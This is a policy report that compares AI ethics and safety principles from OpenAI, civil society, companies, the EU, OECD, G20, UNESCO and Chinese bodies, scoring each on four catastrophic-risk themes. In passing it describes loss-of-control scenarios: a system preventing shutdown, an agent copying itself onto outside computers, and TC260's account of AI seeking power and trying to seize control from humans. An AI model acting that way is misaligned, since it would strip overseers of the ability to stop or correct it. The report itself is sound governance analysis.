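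In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. On 26 April 2026, the chief executive published a new list of five principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The list does not include the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor.

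The nearest replacement for the old clause is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment and safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old clause in one way, because it allows for a joint pause regardless of who is ahead. But it specifies no condition that would trigger a pause, and OpenAI would not be breaking a commitment if the expectation proved wrong.

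Altman also writes that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but *Our principles* mentions neither the Charter nor the missing clause. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but in a policy agenda published that month, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. It is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by its 2018 promise.

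The wording on risk has become more explicit. Altman accepts a responsibility to prevent "catastrophic harm" and calls for society-wide defences in case AI makes it easier to create a new pathogen, so his statement gets a 3 on catastrophic risk. It gets a 2 on value alignment for its references to technical alignment, and the other two grades stay at 1. OpenAI's more recent statement, *Built for broad benefit*, says that powerful systems must remain "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". This describes what the systems should be like more clearly than anything in the Charter, although it refers to intent and not to values.

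Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company. The removal seems to matter mainly as the loss of a promise, because the word never required OpenAI to do anything in particular.

### A duty to switch systems off

The clearest clause on loss of control came from privacy campaigners. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, announced its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) on 23 October at an international conference of data protection commissioners in Brussels. Most of the 12 guidelines concern fairness, transparency and accountability in areas like employment, credit and criminal sentencing. The last, the "Termination Obligation", requires an institution to terminate its AI system "if human control of the system is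 no longer possible".

The guidelines score 3 on loss of control because they specify who must do what and when. They score 1 on the other three risks, which they cover through general duties to assess systems and protect public safety.

A late change in wording worsened a logical problem in the clause. In the draft of 9 October, The Public Voice required an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control" of it, so the institution would have to act while it still could. In the final version, the duty begins only once control is no longer possible. If control includes the ability to stop the system, the institution would by then be unable to comply.

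The clause makes sense if control means the ability to direct a system's decisions. A bank that no longer understands or governs its lending program can still shut it down, and should. The draft also referred to the institution's control, so it would have covered a system that hackers had taken over. The final text refers to human control, so it would not cover that case, because a system run by hackers is still under human control.

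The campaigners probably had the bank in mind. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) limits the guidelines to systems that affect people's rights and calls the duty "the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system". The memorandum lists the Asilomar principles and the first IEEE draft among its references, so the campaigners knew of the wider debate, but it describes no machine that resists being switched off. They were concerned with present-day harms, though people concerned with superintelligence would want the same clause for different reasons.

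On 26 October, three days after the launch, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018), a campaign group in Washington, included the guidelines in its comments to the US National Science Foundation on the national AI research strategy.

Other scientists used "loss of control" to mean more than losing control of a single system. Writing for the Federation of German Scientists in reply to the Asilomar principles, Bartosch and colleagues argued that nuclear war, climate catastrophe and the release of self-spreading engineered genes all involve a process in which people lose control over further developments. On this view, people lose control of a technology's whole course of development, and switching off one system would do little to restore it.

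### The Montréal Declaration

One complaint about Asilomar was that the public had no part in it. The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an initiative of the Université de Montréal, came out of a public consultation. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, one of its leaders, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the process had produced 10 principles, 60 sub-principles and 35 policy recommendations (testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca). The principles are not ranked, and one may matter more than another depending on the circumstances.

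Two of the ten principles in *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* concern safety and control. Under the principle of prudence, which the published booklet calls "caution", everyone involved in AI development should anticipate the adverse consequences of AI use, as far as possible, and take appropriate measures to avoid them. Its sub-principles cover testing before release and limits on sharing algorithms whose misuse would endanger public health or safety. The principle of responsibility is that AI must not contribute to "lessening the responsibility of human beings when decisions must be made". Under this principle, for example, only a human being may decide to kill.

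Both principles are about people. The principle of prudence would require precautions from a developer who expects a self-improving system to escape control, but also from one who expects a chatbot to leak addresses, and its wording does not refer specifically to the first case. The declaration scores 1 on all four risks.

This is some, though not strong, evidence of what a broader group than the one at Asilomar would have written. People at a consultation mostly discuss the topics the organisers give them, and they may leave out superintelligence because nobody has raised it.

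### Company principles

Other companies' principles were less ambitious than OpenAI's. The best-known contain general safety clauses but nothing more specific on the four risks. *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) collected lists from IBM, Microsoft, Sony and others.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Its tenets, like the first IEEE draft, predate the Asilomar list. Members commit to making AI research and technology robust, reliable and trustworthy, and to keeping it within "secure constraints", a phrase that could refer equally well to containing a dangerous system or to ordinary computer security.

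Microsoft set out six principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. "Reliability and safety" means that a system should work as intended and cope with unexpected conditions, a requirement that would apply to a braking system as much as to an AI model.

Google published its principles in June 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. It promised to build and test its systems for safety, to follow best practice in AI safety research, and to keep its technology under "appropriate human direction and control". It also listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms. The reference to AI safety research goes slightly further than Microsoft's wording, because that field studies misaligned and uncontrollable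 systems. But Google did not name those dangers, and its commitment to "appropriate" human control concerns oversight.

In February 2025 Google replaced this text with three broader principles and dropped the list of excluded applications. Most of the criticism was about weapons. The treatment of the four risks hardly changed, since the new text calls for human oversight, testing, monitoring and safety research, again a general safety clause. By then Google had begun to write about dangerous capabilities in a separate document, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024. Google's principles alone therefore understate the company's stated concern about advanced AI.

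| Text | Value alignment | Loss of control | Recursive self-improvement | Catastrophic or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE, first draft, 2016 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| IEEE, second draft, 2017 (summary only) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| IEEE, first edition, 2019 (principles and summary) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Altman, five principles for OpenAI, 2026 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
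| The Public Voice, Universal Guidelines, 2018 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Montréal Declaration, 2018 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partnership on AI, tenets, 2016 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft, principles, 2018 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google, principles, 2018 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google, revised principles, 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Recursive self-improvement received the least attention. It appeared only in IEEE's drafts and in no final text, although other groups could have copied the wording of Asilomar's principle 22.

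### From specific risks to "non-maleficence"

By 2018 there were enough lists for scholars to start combining them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues compared six documents, containing 47 principles in all, for AI4People, a European forum on the social impact of AI. The documents included the Asilomar list, the Montréal Declaration, the Partnership on AI's tenets and the general principles from IEEE's second draft. The group concluded that five principles could cover all 47. Four came from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The fifth was explicability, meaning people can understand how an AI system works and who is responsible for it. Floridi and Josh Cowls presented the same five in 2019 as a unified framework for AI in society.

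The specific risks dropped out in stages. The comparison used only IEEE's general principles, so it left out the chapter on superintelligence. It did include the Asilomar clauses, and Floridi and colleagues mention the threat of recursive self-improvement when they discuss non-maleficence, but only as one of several examples, along with invasions of privacy and the misuse of AI. In the summary of the framework, non-maleficence stands for "privacy, security and 'capability caution'".

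Asilomar's principle 19, titled "Capability caution", warned against strong assumptions about the limits of future AI. Under the heading of non-maleficence, the title reads more like advice to be careful with capable systems, which is hard to disagree with and doesn't require a view about the future.

The synthesis improved on Asilomar in one respect. Under autonomy, Floridi and colleagues argued that people should be able, at least in principle, to override any decision they have delegated to a machine, which Asilomar's clause on human control does not require. The five principles still score only 1 on each risk, or at best 2 on loss of control. The surrounding discussion would score 2 on recursive self-improvement.

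The headings in Floridi and Cowls's synthesis are a poor measure of agreement, because non-maleficence covers both a promise to encrypt patients' records and a demand for strict control of self-improving systems. Any synthesis leaves things out, and Floridi and Cowls never claimed that everyone who wanted to avoid harm had the same harm in mind.

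## Principles from the EU, OECD, G20 and UNESCO, 2018–2024

While scholars were merging existing lists, governments began to negotiate their own principles. An expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The OECD's member governments adopted AI principles in May, and the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, copied them in June. UNESCO's member states adopted a much longer text in 2021, and the OECD revised its principles in 2024.

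None of these texts is legally binding. All call for safe AI under some form of human oversight. Only the EU guidelines mention AGI in their final version, in a footnote.

### The EU experts' draft of December 2018

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018. Its 52 members came from organisations including companies, universities, consumer groups and trade unions. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) reports that the Commission wanted something more practical than another list of principles, with concrete steps that developers and users of AI could take.

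The AI HLEG published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018 and invited comments. The draft took its five ethical principles from the AI4People synthesis by Floridi and colleagues. Its discussion of non-maleficence covers physical, psychological, financial and social harm, biased data, political polarisation and the environment, but not self-improving systems, although Floridi and colleagues had mentioned recursive self-improvement under the same principle.

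Self-improving systems came up in a separate section on "critical concerns". Four of these concerns were fairly near-term: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, mass scoring of citizens by public authorities, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth was "potential longer-term concerns". The experts warned in introducing it that it had been "highly controversial" among them and that they had not agreed on whether, or how far, it was a concern.

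The draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in December 2018, acknowledged that all current AI was limited to particular domains and needed trained people to specify its targets. But they also described possible later developments that might be very improbable and, in some cases, very harmful. The three examples were artificial consciousness, "artificial moral agents" that reach and act on their own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself recursively without supervision. The draft recommended keeping such possibilities in mind and investing in reducing the uncertainty about them.

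Most of the substance was in the footnotes. In one, the experts warned that an AGI capable of developing a more powerful successor "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them". They said nobody could be sure the original goals would survive such a complicated process. They excluded current systems from this warning, including those that learn gradually from experience.

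This footnote explains the danger better than anything in the Asilomar list, where value alignment and recursive self-improvement are separate principles with no stated connection. The EU experts described how self-improvement could cause misalignment. Good alignment work on the first system might not be enough, because the danger could come from its distant descendant.

The draft scores 2 on value alignment, recursive self-improvement and catastrophic risk. The experts wanted research on self-improving AGI to respect "safety conditions" and the ethics of risk, but didn't specify any conditions, so it would be hard to show that a laboratory had broken them. A lenient grader could give it a 3.

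The draft scores 1 on loss of control. Its passage on weapons describes military settings in which people have given up almost all control, which differs from being unable to take it back, though a 2 could be justified here as well. The rest of the draft deals with ordinary oversight. For example, it says that more autonomous systems need more testing and stricter governance, and that employees should be free to depart from an AI system's recommendation.

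### What the experts changed by April 2019

The group received more than 500 comments and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group kept the longer-term concerns but moved them, shortened them and removed the most specific part.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | First chapter, on ethical foundations | Closing section of examples, after the practical checklist |
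| Examples of long-term concerns | In the main text, with explanatory footnotes | In a single footnote, without explanation |
| Recursive self-improvement | Named, with a warning about lost alignment | Absent |
| Likelihood and harm | Probability perhaps very low, harm possibly very high | High impact, uncertain development |
| Request | Invest resources in reducing uncertainty | Assess the topics regularly |
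| Disagreement | A notice that members had not agreed | "Some" see these as concerns, "many others" find them unrealistic |

The surviving footnote lists AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI". The final text adds superintelligence to the list but does not explain why any of these might be dangerous.

Smuha, who coordinated the expert group for the Commission, reports that most members accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks. They argued until the last hour of their last meeting over whether AGI and artificial moral agents were examples of such risks. The group put what it agreed on in the main text and the disputed examples in a footnote.

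According to a statement at the front of the final guidelines, the members support the overall framework but don't necessarily agree with every sentence. The list of names is therefore good evidence of support for the framework, but very weak evidence of what any member thinks about superintelligence.

The final text is still graded 2 on catastrophic risk, but only barely, because the experts still acknowledged high-impact long-term concerns and mentioned superintelligence as a possible example. It calls for regular assessments but doesn't say who should carry them out, so it falls short of a 3. The grade for recursive self-improvement drops to 1.

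Value alignment also stays at 2, but for a different reason. The guidelines require AI systems to be ethical, "ensuring alignment with ethical norms", and suggest methods such as building in rules that a system must always follow. IEEE's 2019 first edition also kept this modest kind of alignment. It suits systems that change little after their designers finish them, but the deleted footnote was about systems that change substantially.

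Human oversight got much more attention. The final guidelines distinguish between a person who can intervene in every decision, one who monitors the system as it runs, and one who decides whether and when to use it. The checklist includes a question about whether there is a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. These are sensible precautions for one system in use. The guidelines do not discuss a system that might prevent anyone from pressing the button, so loss of control stays at 1.

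### Metzinger's account and the coordinator's

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, described the drafting in an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks. He also called them a compromise he was not proud of, but the best text in the world on the subject.

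His main complaint was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. He told Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines* that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the retailer Zalando, to define them. The two held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives then pressed for the term to be removed from the document. Metzinger (2019) wrote in slides for a European Parliament panel in March 2019 that no non-negotiable red lines were left.

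Other evidence supports at least part of this. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes an earlier, leaked draft with a list of "Red Lines", applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft published in December 2018, the heading had become "critical concerns". The experts had therefore softened the section before they published the draft for consultation, so the consultation can't have been the original cause.

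Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies and three from lobbying associations, together half the group, but only four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that industry participants were keen to play down the risks of AI. She said the head of Digitaleurope, a lobbying association for technology companies, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. The head of the association declined to comment.

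The evidence that industry also got rid of the passage on AGI is much weaker. None of the red lines that Metzinger listed for Klöver and Fanta concerned AGI, so the two deletions were separate. The people who reportedly fought hardest against the passage were academics. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, the philosopher behind the AI4People synthesis, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document.

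Klöver and Fanta mention that Floridi had been willing to advise Google on its ethics board. But he had expressed his doubts before then, arguing in a 2016 magazine essay that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible. That belief would have given him a good reason to keep AGI out of a practical guide, even without a company's influence.

Smuha likewise writes that, across the whole group, members' opinions on the most controversial subjects, including AGI, often did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. The public consultation showed a similar split, and Smuha cites AGI and artificial moral agents as the most blatant example of irreconcilable comments.

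In an article published a few months after the guidelines, Smuha also answers the wider charge of "ethics washing", the use of voluntary ethics to put off binding law. The Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines, so critics who wanted law were blaming the wrong people. The same experts recommended in June 2019 that the EU explore binding rules on the critical concerns. Because the group had to adopt its documents by consensus, no camp could impose its views on the others.

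The last of these arguments is only half right. Consensus prevents one camp from imposing a sentence on the rest, but it also makes it easier for a determined minority to keep a sentence out. The group could have voted on disputed points if consensus had failed. Members could also have written dissenting opinions, but none did, and all 52 signed, including Metzinger.

The accounts also differ on how much of the long-term passage survived. A short paragraph remained in the main text, so Klöver and Fanta are wrong to report that the passage disappeared completely apart from a hint in a footnote. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) quotes a fairer version of the complaint from Metzinger's op-ed, which describes a loss of "genuine normative substance at the level of long-term risks". Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment, having worked with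 him on wording for the guidelines that the group did not use.

Some of the red lines returned as law in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires chatbots to be recognisable as machines. The Act does not apply to military systems. It also addresses concerns about the most capable models, which arose separately from the red lines and are expressed partly in wording reused from texts of 2023.

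### The OECD principles of 2019

The OECD's governments adopted the Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence on 22 May 2019. Forty-two countries signed up at the outset: the organisation's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment rather than a legal obligation, and governments that adhere to it are expected to do their best to carry it out.

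The OECD Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI and five recommendations for governments. The fourth principle, on robustness, security and safety, is closest to this report's subject. Under it, AI systems should function appropriately throughout their lives and not pose "unreasonable safety risk", whether in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions.

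To achieve this under the 2019 version, developers and operators should keep records of data, processes and decisions, so that somebody can later work out why a system did what it did. They should also manage risks continuously at each stage of a system's life, including risks to privacy, digital security and safety, and the risk of bias.

All this resembles product safety law. In explaining the principle, the OECD defines robustness as the ability to withstand adverse conditions such as a cyberattack, and notes that existing consumer protection laws already help define which safety risks are unreasonable. A manufacturer of driverless cars would know roughly how to apply the principle. It should test the brakes in the rain, expect some owners to misuse the car, and keep logs in case of a crash.

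The principle covers the extreme risks too, since a system that might escape human control and kill everyone poses an unreasonable safety risk. But a government could carry out the principle in full without considering that possibility. Consumer law has no standard for how much risk of human extinction is reasonable, and analyzing a system's decisions after the fact is useful only if people survive and remain in control.

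The section on human-centred values in the 2019 principles also calls for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", a mild form of oversight. The text scores 1 on all four risks.

### Adoption by the G20

G20 ministers responsible for trade and the digital economy met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and attached AI principles to their statement. They took the text from the OECD Recommendation. G20 leaders welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit later that month and described them as non-binding.

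The G20's adoption of the OECD wording on robustness, security and safety mainly added countries. China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had not adhered to the OECD text, but they accepted the same wording as G20 members. The US and Chinese governments have agreed on few other statements about AI in such detail.

The ministers "supported" the five principles, including the one on safety. They only "took note" of the OECD's advice on national policy, a diplomatic phrase that implies almost no commitment.

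This is the broadest agreement by signature, and it was easy to reach because the text required little that anyone might dispute. The G20 principles score 1 on each risk, as does the text they copy.

### The OECD's revision of 2024

The OECD revised its AI principles on 3 May 2024, when the Recommendation containing them had 47 adherents, including the European Union. ChatGPT had by then made general-purpose AI familiar to ministers, and the OECD presented the revision as a response to new technology, especially generative AI. The changes covered misinformation, misuse, transparency, responsible business conduct and the environment as well as safety.

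The OECD moved record-keeping and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle. In their place, it added a recommendation that mechanisms exist, "as appropriate", to let people safely override, repair or decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". The revised text also replaces the capacity for human determination with "human agency and oversight".

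The new clause could be a response to loss of control, since people have by definition not lost control of an AI system they can always override or decommission. The reference to undesired behaviour also suggests this, because it covers systems that work well technically but do things nobody wanted, as well as systems that break down.

The OECD clause also avoids the logical problem in The Public Voice's termination duty, which begins too late. It calls for the means of stopping a system to be in place beforehand, while they can still be built.

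Still, the clause reads more naturally as a demand for oversight of one system at a time. "Undue harm" is a low threshold that a program wrongly denying people housing benefit would meet, and "repaired" is a word for faulty products. The clause applies to every kind of AI system, and for nearly all of them an off switch and a competent technician would be enough. The OECD did not describe a case where the off switch fails, or where a system has reasons to keep people from using it.

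If a company releases an AI agent that copies itself onto computers the company doesn't own, and nobody can then shut down all the copies, the mechanisms were inadequate and the company has fallen short of the principle. The clause therefore applies to some cases of loss of control, though loss of control is not its subject. Depending on how careful a government is, it could use the clause to justify anything from quite demanding rules for advanced systems to a stop button on a chatbot.

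Under the strict rule used here, the revised principles score 1 on loss of control because they never name it. This is one of the harder grades to decide, because the score would rise to 3 if the demand for working override mechanisms counted as a request made because of the risk. The higher score is less justified because the clause doesn't specify who must put the mechanisms in place, and "as appropriate" allows someone to decide that none are needed. The other three grades also remain at 1.

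The revision did not change the G20's principles, which are an annex to a 2019 ministerial statement. China and Russia have therefore accepted the original safety clause through the G20, but not the later clause on overriding and decommissioning.

### UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has the widest formal support of any text in this group. All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, took no part in the decision because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

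The Recommendation is not a treaty, but members must bring it to the attention of their national authorities and report on what they have done about it.

UNESCO's section on human oversight says states should make sure that they can always trace ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. It includes public oversight as well as oversight by individuals, which is broader than the EU's stop button. People may choose to rely on AI because it works well, but the decision to cede control "in limited contexts" must remain theirs, and an AI system can never take over final responsibility.

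The best-known sentence in UNESCO's Recommendation is "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." "As a rule" leaves room for exceptions, including some that governments would want, such as a missile defence system that must react faster than any officer could. UNESCO's members still set a default against delegating decisions where lives are at stake, which Asilomar's principle on human control does not.

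The principle of proportionality is a second restriction. An AI method should suit a legitimate aim, respect human rights and have a sound scientific basis, and its use should not go beyond what the aim requires. A human should make the final decision when the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or when the decision may be a matter of life and death. States should also assess risks and act to prevent harm to people, society or the environment.

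The word "irreversible" in UNESCO's rule comes closer to the concerns of AI safety than anything in the OECD principles. Releasing a system that people might never be able to shut down would clearly be an irreversible decision. But the rule would allow it as long as a human made the decision, because it doesn't limit what that person may choose.

UNESCO's members noted that AI could in the long term challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency", with consequences for human autonomy, worth and dignity. The worry is about how people will see themselves once machines can do much of what humans do, and it would apply even if the machines were completely obedient.

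The full Recommendation does not mention AGI, superintelligence, catastrophic risk or existential risk, although it has over a hundred paragraphs and includes chapters on culture, gender, education, health and the environment. It scores 1 on all four risks. As with OpenAI's Charter, the scale slightly underrates the UNESCO text, whose clauses on life-and-death and irreversible decisions are much more definite than a call for "safe and robust" AI.

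| Text | Legal status | Adopted or endorsed by | Value alignment | Loss of control | Recursive self-improvement | Catastrophic or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU experts, draft, 2018 | Working document | Published for comment only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| EU experts, final guidelines, 2019 | Voluntary guidelines | All 52 experts; the Commission expressed support | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
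| OECD, 2019 | Non-binding recommendation | 42 countries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G20, 2019 | Non-binding principles | 19 countries and the EU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Non-binding recommendation, with reporting | 193 member states | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OECD, revised 2024 | Non-binding recommendation | 47 adherents, including the EU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Why the negotiators kept to general clauses

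The EU's drafting record offers the clearest explanation for the general wording. The experts disagreed about whether AGI was a realistic prospect, had nine months to finish, and wanted a document that everyone would sign. In those circumstances, each side objects to the other's specifics and only a general clause remains.

The group's task also contributed to this. Smuha stresses that the Commission wanted operational guidance, and the experts wrote a checklist for organisations that were already using AI. A hospital buying software to read X-rays can check whether a doctor can overrule it, but can't do anything useful about recursive self-improvement. A question on that subject would probably have made the rest of the checklist look less serious.

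No participant seems to have published a comparable account of the OECD or UNESCO negotiations, so any explanation there has to rest on circumstantial evidence. The OECD adopts recommendations by mutual agreement of its members, which gives any determined government considerable power over the wording. UNESCO can adopt a recommendation by majority vote, but its members aimed for a text they could all support. The need for broad agreement plausibly filtered out contested predictions, as it did in Brussels, but it is also possible that nobody proposed any.

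Timing explains part of the pattern. The EU, OECD and UNESCO texts of 2019 and 2021 came before ChatGPT, when few ministers had any reason to think about AGI. But timing can't explain the OECD's revision of May 2024. By then many of the same governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which deals openly with catastrophic harm and loss of control, yet they left such language out of the OECD principles.

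The most likely reason is that the OECD wrote its principles for all AI systems, from spam filters to the most capable models, without a separate category for the most capable. A clause about loss of control would make no sense for a spam filter. To write one for frontier AI, governments would first have had to divide AI systems into classes and agree on the boundaries, which was easier to do in a new declaration than in a revision of an old one.

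## Chinese principle statements, 2019–2026

China has accepted general safety clauses through the G20 and UNESCO that do not mention superintelligence or extinction. Most texts that do mention them have so far come from American and European experts, but some Chinese texts also raise catastrophic risks. Chinese researchers called for work on the risks of superintelligence in 2019, and in 2024 a Chinese standards committee warned that AI might try to seize control from humans. The strongest wording is in technical guidance, and China's diplomatic texts were much milder until 2026.

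### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) on 25 May. Two of the 15 principles are most relevant to safety and catastrophic risk. Under "Control Risks", developers should keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems, a goal that also applies to ordinary systems such as warehouse robots. "Long-term Planning" encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and strategic designs to keep AI beneficial. A third principle calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

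The lead drafter was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A year earlier, in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) had complained that most of the 27 lists they compared left out AGI and superintelligence, and recommended long-term planning for both. The Beijing clause matches that recommendation. The Asilomar list was among the 27, so the clause isn't evidence that Chinese researchers arrived at the concern independently. But most of the other lists were Western, and their drafters had not addressed the subject.

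Tsinghua University, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the principles. So did an industry alliance that, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), included Baidu. Their endorsement did not commit them to any particular research.

The Beijing principles score 1 on all four risks. The clause on long-term planning refers to the risks of superintelligence without describing them or their size. A lenient grader could give it a 2 on catastrophic risk, since few people think the risks of superintelligence would be small. The principles also require AI research to conform to human values, but this requirement applies to researchers, not to a system's goals.

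### "Safe" and "controllable" in Chinese

The Chinese government's texts are hard to grade in translation because 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety, as in preventing accidents, and security, as in keeping out attackers or protecting the state. English translators have to choose one meaning or print both. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by the Chinese research academy CAICT, uses the word for AI safety, network security and data security in a single sentence.

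The choice between "safety" and "security" in English translations can be fairly arbitrary. Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. A translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (Xi, 2026), uses "safety" in the same question.

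Differences in translation can also look like changes in policy. The foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" AI, and its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) aims for "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". The change from "secure" to "safety" probably reflects different translators rather than a shift in China's priorities. Both lists appear to translate the same four-part formula, which CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk, quotes from the 2023 text as 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性.

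The second word, 可控 (*kekong*), means "controllable", without specifying by whom. A controllable system could be one that people can switch off, one that never produces banned political content, or one that doesn't depend on American chips. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology as possible meanings.

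The opposite term, 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control"), is more informative, because a drafter who uses it must have at least some failure in mind.

### Government principles, 2019 to 2023

A national expert committee published the government's first general principles on 17 June 2019. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019), a full translation, gives the heading of the fifth principle as "Secure/safe and controllable". Under this principle, AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and harder to tamper with. Controllability here is an engineering quality like the others. In the last principle, the committee calls for continued research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI".

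Zeng was also a member of this committee, according to New America, which published the same translation. The committee's last principle resembles his clause on long-term planning from three weeks earlier, but does not use the words "AGI" and "superintelligence". No account of the drafting seems to exist, so the reason is unknown. The EU's experts had made a similar cut that spring.

The committee went further on control in its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, people have "the right to terminate AI system operations at any time", and AI must always be "under human control". The second phrase more likely refers to people's control over the systems they use than to humanity's control over AI in general, because it follows a list of rights to refuse an AI service, withdraw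 from it and stop it.

Another translation, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has "suspend" instead of "terminate" and "meaningful human control" instead of "human control". The first difference matters because a right to suspend a system may not include a right to shut it down permanently. "Meaningful human control" is a familiar phrase from debates about autonomous weapons. In this translation, suppliers should also be ready to help "relevant entities", presumably including the authorities, intervene in AI systems in accordance with the law. The Georgetown translators note that the document specifies no means of enforcement or penalties.

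The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a proposal to other governments, gives the organisations that develop AI the duty to keep it under human control and calls on countries to stop terrorists from misusing it. According to the official English text, the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity". The Chinese original, which Backer (2024) reproduces, refers to humanity's fate, which is slightly more dramatic, but neither version describes a catastrophe.

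All three texts score 1 on every risk. These low scores are poor evidence of what Chinese officials believed, because China endorsed the far more explicit Bletchley Declaration the month after it published the Initiative.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The explicit language came from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards and drafts many of the country's technical standards for AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) describes a risk that AI will become "uncontrollable in the future". Systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans".

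TC260 listed loss of control last among its "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order, and proposed little to prevent it. The closest countermeasure is a call for emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors. TC260 also says users in those sectors should keep AI "subject to human control" and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident, but this is ordinary oversight. The framework therefore scores 2 on loss of control.

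TC260 does better on misuse. It warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and wanted developers to exclude sensitive data about such weapons from training. This scores 3 on catastrophic risk. Its request for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" barely scores 3 on value alignment. The committee also proposed registering AI systems above an unspecified threshold of computing and reasoning capacity.

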